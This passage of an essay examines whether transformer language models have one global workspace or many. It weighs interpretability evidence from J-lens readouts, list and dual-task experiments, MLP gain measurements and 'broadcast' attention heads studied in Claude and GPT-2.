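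The loop lets a state in layer 40 at one position affect layer 3 at the next if it changes which token is chosen. However, that choice carries little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it conveys at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, while the stream it came from has thousands of dimensions. Attention carries far more information from one position to the next, but only into higher layers.

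Gurnee and colleagues say it may be reasonable to treat a model's writing and re-reading of its own text as one of the ways it computes with its workspace. A human workspace does not depend on such a loop, because recurrent brain activity can sustain and develop a thought that has not been put into words.

Generation therefore makes it more plausible that successive positions are moments of one workspace, but it gives less support to the idea that the whole context is a workspace all at once. The loop also runs only when the model is writing, so a model that reads a long document and answers with one word has hardly used it.

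### A common format without common contents

Positions that represent "animal" in the same way could still be as separate as two people who both speak English. The two people have a common format for their thoughts, but they don't have the same thoughts, and neither can use the other's until one of them speaks.

In a transformer, a common format is especially weak evidence of sharing, because the same weights are applied at every position and would tend to produce a common format anyway. If all the attention heads were removed and the rest of the network were trained, each position would still pass through the same MLPs and end at the same unembedding matrix, so "dog" would look the same wherever it occurred. But no position could affect any other, so each token would have its own isolated store despite the common format.

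Butlin and his co-authors make a similar point about J-space. The J-lens finds contents by their tendency to promote later words, and many contents could share that tendency but little else. They imagine one group of representations useful for arithmetic and another useful for creative writing, with little influence on each other. The J-lens would find both groups, though they would not form a unified stream.

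The best reply is that real transformers do have attention heads, and that these also use the same matrices at every position. A head that can extract "animal" from the stream at "dog" can do the same at "it" without any translation. Nanda adds that if many circuits write a concept and many others read it, it is efficient for them all to use the same direction for that concept, just as programmers agree on an interface between parts of a program. The common format would then exist because contents move between positions.

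This reply seems right about what the architecture allows, but it does not show how much information the positions exchange. Some evidence also suggests that the format is less uniform than the reply implies. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey, who found that a model can represent the same facts about a person or thing in two formats, one for whatever the text is currently discussing and one for whatever it discussed earlier. When asked explicitly about those facts, the model could access only the format for the current subject. If this holds widely, attention can reach some information in the context that is not in a form the model can report.

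### Memory or workspace

That finding leads to a more serious objection. People can remember what they had for breakfast, but the memory is not in their workspace all day. It enters the workspace when something prompts them to recall it. The streams at earlier positions may likewise form a searchable record that feeds a workspace at the current position without being part of it.

The key-value cache looks much more like a memory than a workspace. It grows with every token, and a new entry does not have to displace an old one, so it has no bottleneck. Its entries also include much that the J-lens does not detect, such as the running count of characters in a line. If the workspace included everything that attention can reach, it would include most of what the theory places outside it.

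The list experiments support the same conclusion. When the 80 words were unrelated, the J-lens at each comma showed only a few of the latest ones. Attention could still reach the earlier words in the context, but they were no longer among the contents ready for use at that point. Gurnee and colleagues also make this distinction, describing the workspace at each position as limited but its access to the past as unlimited. They say that because of attention, the workspace does not have to maintain its own contents.

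Defenders of a single workspace can draw on the same researchers' comparison with activity-silent working memory. According to activity-silent accounts, people can hold an item in mind without neurons firing continuously. Brief changes in the strength of synapses store the item, and a cue reactivates it. If a content can leave a human workspace and return a few seconds later, a content missing from J-space at some positions may still belong to one continuing workspace.

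Attention resembles this kind of storage mathematically. Suppose that a head leaves out the softmax and weights each earlier position by the plain product of its own query $q_i$ with that position's key $k_j$. With $v_j$ for the values, its output is

$$\sum_{j \le i} v_j \,\big(k_j^{\top} q_i\big) \;=\; \Big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\, q_i .$$

The sum in brackets on the right is a matrix of connection strengths. Each new token changes it slightly, as brief synaptic changes would, and a later query retrieves the stored content without anything having to stay active in the meantime. Real heads use the softmax, so the equation does not hold exactly for them, and they keep every entry separately. A cache entry also remains unchanged for as long as the program stores it, whereas a synaptic trace fades within seconds.

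The comparison gives good grounds for calling the record working memory, but weaker grounds for calling it part of the workspace. The neuronal theory requires a content to be active and broadcast, and a silent item is neither until something reactivates it. The view is therefore much more plausible if it treats positions as successive moments than if it puts every position in the workspace at once. On the first version, the active contents at successive positions would form one workspace with a history, and the cache would be the memory it draws on.

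Lindsey proposed a relevant test after discussions with Dehaene and Naccache. In animals and people, learning that one stimulus predicts another seems to require conscious access when there is a gap of a second or two between them, but not when they overlap. The equivalent for Claude is a set of word sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of distractor words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, deleting J-space contents made Claude worse at completing the sequences with longer gaps, but not those in which the two words were adjacent.

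So J-space seems to matter for bridging a gap, which would be surprising if attention could fetch "violin" from the record without it. But the deletion could have interfered when Claude read "violin", during the distractors, or when it had to produce "river". Deleting J-space contents only at the distractors would separate these possibilities. Claude would fail if the content had been passing through those positions, and succeed if it had stored the word and looked it up later.

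### What a change at one position should do

If the whole context is one workspace, changing a content at one position should alter many later positions, including ones with unrelated tasks. Researchers could test this with a passage that implies France without naming it, followed by questions about the country's capital, main language and continent. They would replace "France" with "China" only at the position where Claude first works out the country. On the one-workspace view, all the later answers should change together. If each position has its own workspace, an answer should change only where some attention head has copied the content from the edited position, so one answer might change while another stays the same.

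The test would have to hide earlier answers from later questions, because the word "Paris" would point back to France. It would also have to make the swap early enough in the network that other positions had not yet made their own copies. Otherwise the later answers could stay the same even in a model with a single workspace. The failed single-position pushes in Qwen are ambiguous for the same reason.

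The closest published result on Claude comes from an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have inserted a thought into its activations and asked what it detected. When they started Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected one, its most likely next word was "elephant". That word was already high in the J-lens at a comma in the user's message, which suggested that Claude was reading its answer from there. The researchers then added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", throughout the user's message. In most trials, Claude named the added concept where the answer belonged, without saying it earlier in the reply.

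Content placed at earlier positions can therefore control a report at a later one. A single workspace requires this kind of access, which counts against any view that positions are sealed off from each other. But the experiment changed every token of the message and covered only one task, so it does not show that content at a single position reaches many unrelated positions.

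## The view that each token position has its own workspace

Gurnee and colleagues use the phrase "per-token-position workspace" only in passing. Taken literally, it means that "Maria fed the dog because it was" has seven workspaces, one for each residual stream, and that a long contract has tens of thousands.

A single position has many of the properties of a workspace in the theory. All the components at that position communicate through one vector, the residual stream, which they read in a fixed order. If a head in layer 40 adds the information that "it" refers to the dog, the MLP in layer 40 can use this at that position, and so can the heads and MLPs of every later layer. These components receive the whole vector, whereas a later position receives only what its attention heads extract through much narrower keys and values.

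A position's contents also affect what enters next, as the theory's condition on selection requires. At each position, a head computes its query from the stream there, so what the position of "it" holds at one layer influences which earlier positions the heads there draw on at the next layer.

In one arithmetic example, the steps of a calculation appeared in order along this path, at a single token position. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and applied the J-lens at the last token. The lens showed none of the relevant numbers through the first third of the network. Then 21, 42 and 49 rose in the ranking together, and they separated at around layer 71. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. The team also replaced activations at different depths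 and found that the same layers mattered for the calculation.

The last position may not have done the whole calculation. The closing bracket comes several tokens earlier, and the residual stream there already had access to everything needed to compute 21. The model may have computed 21 there and used attention to copy it to the last position, where it finished the calculation.

### How much one position holds

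At one position in one layer, J-space is limited to about 25 active J-lens vectors and less than 10% of the variance. These limits don't apply to the total that a thousand positions can hold.

The 25 vectors probably do not amount to 25 contents. Butlin et al. note that a vocabulary can have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", so one concept counts several times. The count would also miss a concept such as "sheepdog" if it has no token of its own. Dehaene and Naccache also think the count is inflated, and note that human working memory is usually said to have three or four slots.

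The lists of 80 words give a more useful estimate, because the researchers knew which words Claude had read. They applied the J-lens at each comma and counted a list word as present if it ranked among the top 25 words in at least one workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far were present at any given comma. This number stayed the same as the list grew, because older words dropped out as new ones came in. At layer 79 alone, only one or two were present.

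These numbers are the best evidence for counting by position. Each comma shows a different handful of recent items, so a single store made up of all the commas would hold most of the list and have no bottleneck. The limit appears only when each position is counted separately, which suggests that it applies to individual positions.

However, the results of the list experiment also fit a single small workspace, with successive token positions as successive moments in its history, so they cannot settle whether there is one workspace or many.

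The results were different for related words. After Claude read only "shark", the readout already included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean", almost none of which were in the list. When all 80 words came from one category, nearly all of them appeared in the readout within the first few items, because Claude was representing the category more than the separate words. The limit therefore seems to apply to unrelated ideas rather than to words.

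When one list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared from the readout after a single colour. They were still in the streams at the earlier commas, because causal masking prevents a later word from altering an earlier stream. The stream at the new comma had never contained them. It started from the embedding of a comma, which is the same for every comma in the list, and the layers below the workspace band then had to assemble its contents afresh. The researchers describe the old words as evicted, which suggests that something emptied a store, but no stream lost its contents.

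This is an advantage for the per-position view. In the brain, a new content displaces an old one from the same neurons. In a transformer, each position selects separately from what is available, and "eviction" means that two neighbouring positions selected differently. Persistence can be described the same way. When "whale" was present at ten commas in a row, each of the ten vectors came to contain it separately, rather than one vector carrying it from comma to comma.

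### Whether to divide further

If the limit is one or two unrelated words per layer, and about six across the band, one could argue that each layer at each position is its own workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say that storing different concepts in different layers increases the effective capacity of J-space.

The layers at one position are much more closely connected than that proposal implies. Each layer adds to a vector that the next layer reads in full, and swapping an intermediate step such as "spider" at lower layers changes the answer that higher layers produce. The column of layers at a position is therefore a reasonable unit.

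Still, the six words may not all be available together. Suppose the J-lens shows "violin" at layer 60, but at layer 79 it shows "river" and no longer shows "violin". If later layers have overwritten "violin", no component above layer 79 can combine the two words by reading the stream at that position. By the test of co-access, the words would then not share a workspace at that depth, even though they share a position. If "violin" is still in the stream in a form that the J-lens does not detect, a component could combine them. The number of words that components can use together at one position is therefore between one and about six, and the J-lens cannot narrow that range.

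### Two tasks at once

People are bad at doing two demanding things at once, and Dehaene and Naccache regard this interference as a signature of the human bottleneck. They suggested testing Claude for the same interference. In the resulting experiment, Claude copied out the sentence about the crookedly hung painting while under instructions to concentrate on two other things.

One version used two concepts, citrus fruits and farm animals. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens showed words for both, interleaved in the ranking. In another version, Claude had to concentrate on citrus fruits and also work out $3^2-2$. The fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer at the next word, "on".

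To measure this over many prompts, the researchers took the tokens where one task's content was among the top ten J-lens words and counted how often the other task's content was too. As a control, they took the second task's content from a separate prompt in which Claude was given only that task. The control gives the overlap to expect if the two tasks don't affect each other.

| What Claude held in mind | Both present at a token | Expected if independent |
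|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a calculation | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts shared tokens about as often as expected by chance, but a calculation and a concept rarely did. A calculation seems to need the position to itself, or at least the part of it that the J-lens detects, while holding an idea in mind does not.

Adding a second task caused little interference overall. Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether each item came near the top of the readout anywhere in the copied sentence. The computed answer did so in 95% of trials when the calculation was the only task and in 72% when Claude also had to hold a concept, the largest drop they found. Dehaene and Naccache call the interference moderate and say it is unclear whether the limit resembles the human one.

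A separate workspace at each position would produce this combination of strong exclusion at a token and little loss over the sentence. Two tasks that cannot fit in one position can use different positions among the many in a sentence. If "ook" and "on" drew on one limited store at the same time, the calculation at "on" should also have competed with the fruit at "ook".

A single workspace that changes from moment to moment remains possible, since a person might also manage the two tasks by alternating between them. But alternation normally requires some record of which task is next, and these results don't show that Claude coordinated its positions in this way. Competition within each position would be enough to keep the contents of the two tasks separate, and over a whole sentence each would probably win at some position.

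### Broadcast from layer to layer

A small store is a workspace only if many processes can use its contents. Within one position, the MLPs are the most important of these processes, because they do most of the nonlinear computation and read only that position's residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether MLPs respond more strongly to J-lens vectors than to other directions.

They took a vector $v$ of length one at layer $\ell$, fed it by itself to the MLP of the next layer, and measured the length of the output. They then divided by the median result for random directions $u$ of the same length:

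$$g(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell+1)}(v) \rVert}{\operatorname{median}_{u}\, \lVert \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell+1)}(u) \rVert}.$$

A gain of 1 means that the MLP treats $v$ like any random direction. For J-lens vectors, the median gain was near 1 below the workspace band, rose to about 10 inside it, and fell again in the last layers. By comparison, the directions that individual neurons in the preceding MLP write to the stream had a gain near 1 at every depth, so the MLPs do not simply amplify whatever the previous layer produces.

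A high gain could come from a few neurons that respond very strongly rather than from a broadcast to many, so the researchers also examined neurons one at a time. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large dictionary of simpler directions, and sorted those directions into six equal groups by how sharply each one pointed to a few J-lens words. They then found the direction that best matched each neuron's input weights. If neurons had no preference, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of them. In the early workspace layers, the group most aligned with the J-lens contained the best match for up to 42% of neurons, and the least aligned group for 6%. Many neurons therefore seem to be set up to read this kind of content.

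Gurnee and colleagues describe the gain as a first approximation, because an MLP normally receives a stream full of other contents and its response to one of them depends on the rest. Butlin and his co-authors raise the more basic worry that some of the amplification may follow from how the researchers chose the vectors. The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's later output, and directions with large effects on the output are likely to have large effects on the intermediate layers too. The comparison using the sparse autoencoder does not remove this worry, because the J-lens also determined which directions went into which group.

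The order of reading and writing is a particular difficulty for the per-position view. The preference for reading J-space content peaked early in the workspace band, while the preference for writing it peaked late. Within a single position, information only moves from earlier layers to later ones, so content that a neuron writes near the top has few layers left to use it. The researchers suggest that the late writing prepares the model's response. That is plausible, but it means that much of the J-space content written at a position arrives too late for broad use there.

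### A subject for each forward pass

In discussing Claude's moral status, Butlin and his co-authors raise the possibility that each forward pass is conscious separately. The corresponding possibility about access is that information can be used together only within a single pass.

During generation with a key-value cache, each pass computes one new stream, so a workspace per pass is the same as a workspace per position. The two can differ when the model reads a prompt, because one pass can compute several streams. Suppose that Claude reads the seven tokens about Maria and writes three more. If the program feeds in the whole prompt at once, the first pass computes seven streams and produces the first new token. Two more passes, with one stream each, produce the other two tokens, for a total of three passes. If the program feeds in the prompt one token at a time, the same job takes nine passes.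 Both methods compute the same vectors in the same nine streams.

The number of subjects should not depend on such engineering choices, so anyone drawn to the idea of one subject per pass should probably prefer one subject per position.

On either version, each subject would be very short-lived. The stream at "was" begins as the embedding of one word, goes through the layers once and ends in a prediction. Nothing at that position continues afterwards, although later positions can attend to the keys and values stored there. Through these, a late position can contain a representation of everything important that came before it, such as a plan for a rhyme at the end of the line. A series of separate workspaces with good access to earlier keys and values would therefore produce text as coherent as a single lasting workspace would. This means that coherent text is no evidence against the proposal,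 and neither would be a model's own report that its thinking feels continuous.

### The same weights at every position

A critic may object that the seven workspaces don't have their own consumers, because each layer's MLP has the same weights at every position. If one consumer receives the contents of all seven streams, those contents seem to have been broadcast to the same place.

The co-access test gives a definite answer here, and it does not depend on how one counts the consumers. Let $f$ be what the MLP computes from one stream. If we treat its runs at all $n$ positions as a single consumer $F$, then

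$$F(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \big(f(z_1), \dots, f(z_n)\big).$$

Changing "dog" to "cat" in the fourth stream alters only the fourth entry of the result, and by the same amount whether the second stream contains "fed", "watched" or anything else. Neither content's effect depends on the other, so this consumer does not use them jointly. If we count seven consumers instead, each has access to only one stream, so none of them uses the two contents jointly either. But the MLP is nonlinear, so if "fed" and "dog" were in the same stream, its response to "dog" could easily depend on "fed".

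MLPs combine contents only within a position. Each layer applies the same MLP weights at every position, but sharing weights does not give one position access to the contents of another.

The same point applies on a larger scale to how companies run these models. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that clusters of graphics processors often interweave the computations for many different chats. He draws on debates about personal identity to set out two positions, that a cluster could host many interwoven minds and that it could host at most one. He finds both coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

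The case is easier to settle for access to information than for minds. One person may ask Claude about a contract while another asks about a rash, and the same weights, on the same chips, may process both within the same fraction of a second, but neither answer can draw on the other conversation. If sharing weights were enough to share a workspace, the two conversations would share one, and the term would no longer have anything to do with the availability of information.

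Defenders of a single workspace can reply that brains also reuse their parts. The same region of visual cortex handles one sight after another, and we count it as one consumer of many contents. If token positions are moments, they can say the same of a reused MLP. But a brain region carries something over from each moment to the next, since its neurons may still be active and their connections may have changed slightly. An MLP is in exactly the same state after processing "dog" as it was before, so its reuse at "was" doesn't connect the two positions any more than it connects the two strangers.

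### Positions that feed one another

Attention creates the most serious problem for the per-position view because it connects the positions. Without attention heads, the seven workspaces would contain almost nothing worth broadcasting. The embedding of "was", for example, contains nothing about Maria or the dog. Heads have to bring that information into the last stream from earlier positions, and they can bring in more at every layer.

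A workspace can get its contents from outside. In Baars's theory, they come from modules outside the workspace, and a human workspace that received nothing from the senses or memory would also be nearly empty. The attention heads at a position can be thought of as its outside sources. They retrieve information from the record of the text, and the layers above then process that information together. Just as two people can talk all day and still have separate minds, two positions can share information and still have separate workspaces.

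This view has a harder time explaining why so much of the work done at one position is useful mainly at others. In Nanda's "Michael Jordan" example, the components that eventually use "basketball" are at later positions, perhaps several sentences on. If a workspace is defined by which components can use its contents, then limiting it to the "Jordan" position leaves out many of the most important ones.

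A defender can answer that those users receive copies. Suppose a head in layer 10 copies information about the dog into the stream at "it", and an experimenter then deletes that information at "dog" from layer 20 upwards. Higher layers can still use the copy at "it". If all positions shared a single store, deleting the information would remove it for every user. The failed single-position pushes on Qwen would fit this view, though they remain ambiguous.

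However, positions can copy content to one another so often and so easily that it matters little which one holds the original. People in conversation have to put their thoughts into words, which others can misunderstand, whereas many attention heads in every layer deliver content in a format that the receiving position can often use directly. At some rate of exchange, it becomes artificial to say that each position has its own workspace, just as it would be artificial to say this of each hemisphere of an intact brain.

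The rate may also vary with depth. The heads that specialise in relaying J-space content are concentrated in the first half of the workspace band. Positions could therefore be closely connected in the layers where their contents are assembled and more independent in the layers where those contents are used. The number of workspaces would then differ between layer 45 and layer 85.

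## The view that attention heads make several broadcasts at once

Information moves between token positions only through attention heads, and each layer of a transformer runs many heads in parallel. In "Maria fed the dog because it was", one head in layer 10 might send information about the dog from "dog" to "because", "it" and "was". Another head in the same layer might send information about feeding from "fed" to the same three positions. On this view, each of these transfers is a broadcast in Baars's sense, so a transformer makes many broadcasts at once and looking for a single one is a mistake.

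The small version of GPT-2 has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. Each head has its own learned matrices, so heads in the same layer can attend to different positions and take different information from them. This allows up to 144 broadcasts in one forward pass.

On the rival reading, the heads only carry a shared broadcast. In the neuronal version of the theory, many neurons with long-range fibres carry one selected representation across the cortex, and nobody counts a separate broadcast for each neuron. The heads of a layer might likewise make one broadcast together, whose content is the sum of what they write.

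### How the outputs add up

The rival reading rests on the way Elhage and colleagues split the output matrix $W_O$ into one block per head. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and at position $i$ each head $h$ mixes the values it has gathered into a short vector $r_i^h$ of 64 numbers. With twelve blocks of 64 columns each, the split is

$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} r_i^{1}\\ \vdots\\ r_i^{12}\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & \cdots & W_O^{12}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r_i^{1}\\ \vdots\\ r_i^{12}\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{h}\, r_i^{h}.$$

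The second equality holds because each column of a matrix multiplies exactly one entry of the vector. The first 64 columns multiply only the numbers from head 1, the next 64 only those from head 2, and so on.

Suppose that the stream has just three dimensions and starts at zero. Head A writes $(2,0,1)$ and head B writes $(0,1,-1)$, so the stream receives

$$(2,0,1) + (0,1,-1) = (2,1,0).$$

A later component that reads the first coordinate gets 2, the value head A wrote there, and one that reads the second gets 1, the value head B wrote. But a component that reads the third coordinate gets 0, as if neither head had written to it.

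More generally, a component that reads along a direction $u$ gets $u \cdot a + u \cdot b$, where $a$ and $b$ are what the two heads wrote. It receives only head A's content if $u \cdot b = 0$. A component with $u = (1,1,0)$ gets 3, which is not enough to determine that 2 came from one head and 1 from the other.

The best argument for a single summed broadcast is that the stream keeps no record of which head wrote what. If head A writes $(1,1,0)$ and head B writes $(1,0,0)$, the stream receives $(2,1,0)$, and any other pair of writes with the same sum would have the same effect on every later layer. But different components can still read the two nonzero coordinates of $(2,1,0)$ separately. The addition therefore rules out counting broadcasts by head, but they might still be counted by the parts of the vector that different components read.

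The cancellation of the third coordinate may not be an accident. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads attend mainly to their own position and write the negative of what they read there, which would clear space in the residual stream. But a head can clear only what earlier layers have written, not what other heads in its own layer are writing. If heads A and B regularly cancelled each other's third coordinate, training would have had to make them write opposite values from the same input.

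Even the first two coordinates are not fully independent. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, roughly by dividing the vector by its length. The vector $(2,1,0)$ has a length of about 2.24, so a component that reads the second coordinate gets about 0.45. If head A had written 20 instead of 2, the same component would get only 0.05. A very strong content can therefore weaken all the others, although one head's output will rarely dominate this much when there are many heads and hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

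### One content spread over several heads

Later layers use only the sum of the heads' outputs, so training does not strongly favour giving each content its own head. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines this with artificial sequences, for which the correct computation is known in advance. Several independent hidden factors generate each sequence, and the transformers trained on them represent each factor in its own subspace, at right angles to the others. Some heads specialised in a single factor, but in other cases several heads worked together on one factor, or a single head contributed to more than one. Correct prediction determines only the total that reaches each subspace, and how the heads divide up the work depends on things such as the number of heads and chance differences in training.

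This is evidence against the simplest version of the view, in which every head is a broadcast. It is still consistent with a version in which every subspace is a broadcast, because the factors stayed separate even where the heads did not.

In a real language model, heads that attend to the same place can also divide work between them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into simple parts and finds that most of the parts used in attention span several heads. One part on the query side and one on the key side, both active on nearly every token, together make heads attend to the last few tokens. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them.

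These heads therefore choose positions by the same rule, but they seem to take different information from them. The subspaces they read from overlapped about as much as random subspaces would, or slightly less, and they mostly wrote to different subspaces. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as weak evidence, and suggest that several heads together can read more from a position than any one could alone. If so, the heads carry different parts of one position's contents to the same destination, and it would be odd to call each part a separate broadcast.

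### Narrow channels in a wide stream

The case for separate broadcasts is stronger where particular components read particular subspaces. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a head works with so few of the stream's dimensions that two heads can easily write to subspaces with nothing in common. Whether a later component receives what a head has written depends on the product of two matrices, the head's output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and the matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ with which the component reads the stream. If $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}} = 0$, the component gets nothing directly from the head, even though both use the same stream. Their composition score measures the strength of the link:

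$$\frac{\lVert W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{in}} \rVert_F\,\lVert W_{\text{out}} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that this score was too noisy to be useful for whole heads in GPT-2 small. They therefore used the singular value decomposition to express each head's matrix as a sum of 64 components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one.

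They tested the components on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier research had found that duplicate-token heads detect that John has appeared twice, inhibition heads pass this on, and a mover head, which copies a name to the output, then attends less to John. In one inhibition head, one of the 64 components matched the mover head's input far better than the rest, at five standard deviations above the average. The researchers also measured how much more attention the mover head gave to Mary than to the first John. Removing the best-matching component from one inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7–14%, but it had little effect for one of the four heads.

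The channel carries very little information. Scaling one component up or down made the mover head avoid either the first name or the second, regardless of which name the sentence repeated. The component therefore transmits something like "avoid the first name" rather than the name "John", and it needs only one dimension of the stream.

This is clearly a separate channel but less clearly a broadcast, because the signal goes from a few inhibition heads to mover heads that attend to names. Merullo and colleagues argue that the same mechanism operates in many tasks that require the model to retrieve something from its context. But using the channel in many tasks doesn't imply that many components read it.

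A single channel can also have a bottleneck. When GPT-2 has to recall an item from a list, it uses a three-dimensional subspace of the stream to mark each item's place in the list. Longer lists crowd this subspace, and the model then has trouble copying the right item, even though the stream has 765 other dimensions. Intervening on the mechanism often improved accuracy by more than 20%. If limited capacity is a mark of a workspace, defenders of the many-broadcasts view can say that each channel has its own limit, which would explain why the stream as a whole is so wide.

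These results come from small models. A head can influence a later head's queries, values or keys. Merullo and colleagues found a narrow channel in one example of influence through queries and one through values, but did not find one for keys.

### Separate routes for words and meanings

Other studies have found heads that carry different kinds of content. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that some heads fetch the name that appears only once in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Judging by the J-lens, another head carries the likely completion of a phrase that expresses a degree or a limit.

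The clearest contrast is between two groups of induction heads, which help a model repeat things. If "Maria" was followed by "Lopez" earlier in a text, then when "Maria" comes up again, an induction head attends to "Lopez" and makes it more likely as the next token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) showed that some of these heads, the token heads, copy individual tokens, while others, the concept heads, attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy each word as a unit of meaning. The model needs the token heads to copy nonsense strings, and the concept heads are responsible for tasks such as translating single words. On ordinary text, both groups work in parallel. Disabling the token heads made models paraphrase passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

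The exact wording of a passage and its meaning are different contents, and the model can lose the wording while keeping the meaning. It is therefore hard to treat them as one content that travels through many heads. Feucht and colleagues describe the two routes as independent.

However, the experiment is more about which heads carry the contents than which components use them. When an intact model copies a sentence, both groups of heads are running, and the same later components may receive both the wording and the meaning. The paraphrases show that the meaning is enough to produce a sensible text when the wording is missing, but not that any component ignores the wording when it is present.

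Comparisons between tasks suggest that different routes share many of their users. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies the components that matter most for each of several tasks, in models including Google's Gemma 2 2B, and checks which ones pairs of tasks share. The vast majority of the shared components are MLP blocks, while attention heads appear mainly among the components that only one task in a pair needs. This would fit a model in which different heads bring different contents to the same MLPs.

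The comparison is coarse, though. A layer has one MLP block and several heads, so two tasks are much more likely to share a block than a head. Two tasks that share a block could still use different neurons within it. To find out whether two contents have the same consumers, one would have to compare individual neurons.

### The heads that relay J-space

If many heads each had their own broadcast, we would not expect a few heads to relay verbalizable content of all kinds. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such heads in Claude. They began with only the weights and tested every head in the workspace layers by feeding it J-lens vectors, one word at a time.

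They scored each head in two ways. The first score is its gain, the average length of its output for the J-lens vectors, divided by the average for random directions. The second, which they call label preservation, measures whether the head delivers a word as the same word. Suppose that the vector for "dog" goes in. If the output points more towards "dog" than towards any other word, "dog" has rank 1 and the head scores 1 for it. If two other words match the output better, "dog" has rank 3 and the head scores one third. In symbols, for J-lens vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ and a head with combined matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the score is

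$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\operatorname{rank}_i},$$

where $\operatorname{rank}_i$ is the place of $\cos(W_{OV}v_i, v_i)$ among all the values $\cos(W_{OV}v_i, v_j)$, from the highest down. The researchers compared this with the score for random directions, so that a head that copies everything indiscriminately would get no credit.

They ranked the heads on both measures, judged each head by the worse of its two ranks, and called the top 1% broadcast heads. They repeated the search for five other sets of directions, including a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors and the output directions of MLP neurons. The best heads for the J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those for any other set.

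A head's weights show what it would carry if it attended to the right position, but not whether the model relies on it. The team therefore disabled the broadcast heads by setting their outputs to zero at every position. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. They counted how many of the top 25 words in the J-lens readout at each position stayed in the top 25 after disabling the heads.

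| Measure | Broadcast heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Top-25 J-lens words that remained, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most probable next token changed | 5% | 2% |

The broadcast heads evidently affect the contents of J-space much more than ordinary prediction. The control is imperfect because it matches the number of heads and their layers but not how much they write. Heads that write more would cause more disruption, whatever they carried. But a third of the top words disappeared while 95% of predictions stayed the same, so the damage was not general.

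### Reporting an injected thought

The most striking effect was on Claude's ability to report an injected thought. To test this ability, the researchers added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" throughout the user's message and checked whether Claude's reply named it.

This is a good test of the heads because the researchers add nothing to the streams of the reply and choose its opening words themselves, so "lightning" can reach the answer only if attention heads carry it there from the message. It also has to travel in a verbalizable form. When the researchers injected the part of a concept's representation outside J-space, Claude seldom reported the concept, even at several times the strength, and almost never did when they also kept the concept from re-entering J-space.

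Disabling the broadcast heads reduced the rate at which Claude reported the injected word from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling random heads raised it slightly. For this task, then, a small group of heads carries most of the relevant content from one position to another, and it does so for many different words.

That is the best evidence against the idea that every content has its own broadcast, but it shows only what the heads do as a group. Butlin and his co-authors point out in their commentary that the measures used to select the heads are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of J-space or transmit its contents with partial fidelity. A head with a label-preservation score of about 0.5 could deliver every word slightly distorted, so that the right word always ranks second, or it could deliver half of the words perfectly and scramble the rest. If one head delivered animals and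 another delivered countries, both would score 0.5, and disabling the two together would prevent reports of either.

Some fragmentation is likely because a head can pass on only as many dimensions as its value vector has, and in most of the workspace band the J-lens vectors spread over far more. Gurnee and colleagues think this explains why the broadcast heads cluster in the first half of the band, where the J-lens vectors occupy fewer dimensions and a single head can carry a larger share of them.

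Butlin and his co-authors would be more convinced that J-space is unified if the broadcast heads covered more of it and copied it more faithfully. One could also disable these heads one at a time. If disabling one head stopped Claude from reporting animals but not countries, the heads would be specialised for different content. If disabling any one of them made all reports slightly worse, they would be contributing to a single broadcast.

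Gurnee and colleagues also compared how strongly different heads respond to the same J-lens vector. The responses varied much more than they did for other directions when measured in the matrices that determine what a head carries, but only moderately more in the matrices that determine where it attends. J-space therefore seems to supply the contents of the broadcasts more than the signals that route them. If much of the routing depends on other information, several broadcasts could run at once without any of them controlling the others.

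### Heads that carry a task

Heads can also carry instructions for what to do with content. If a prompt lists "hot, cold" and "big, small" and then gives "tall", a model will usually continue with "short". It has inferred from the examples that it should give opposites, and it can represent this task as a single vector, called a function vector. Adding that vector to the residual stream when the model processes a different text can make it give an opposite there too.

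Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a few heads carry such vectors, at depths similar to those of their own broadcast heads, and that the vectors can be read as words. The similarity suggests that broadcasting through a few heads may be common, but it does not show that the two groups are the same heads, since a layer can contain both.

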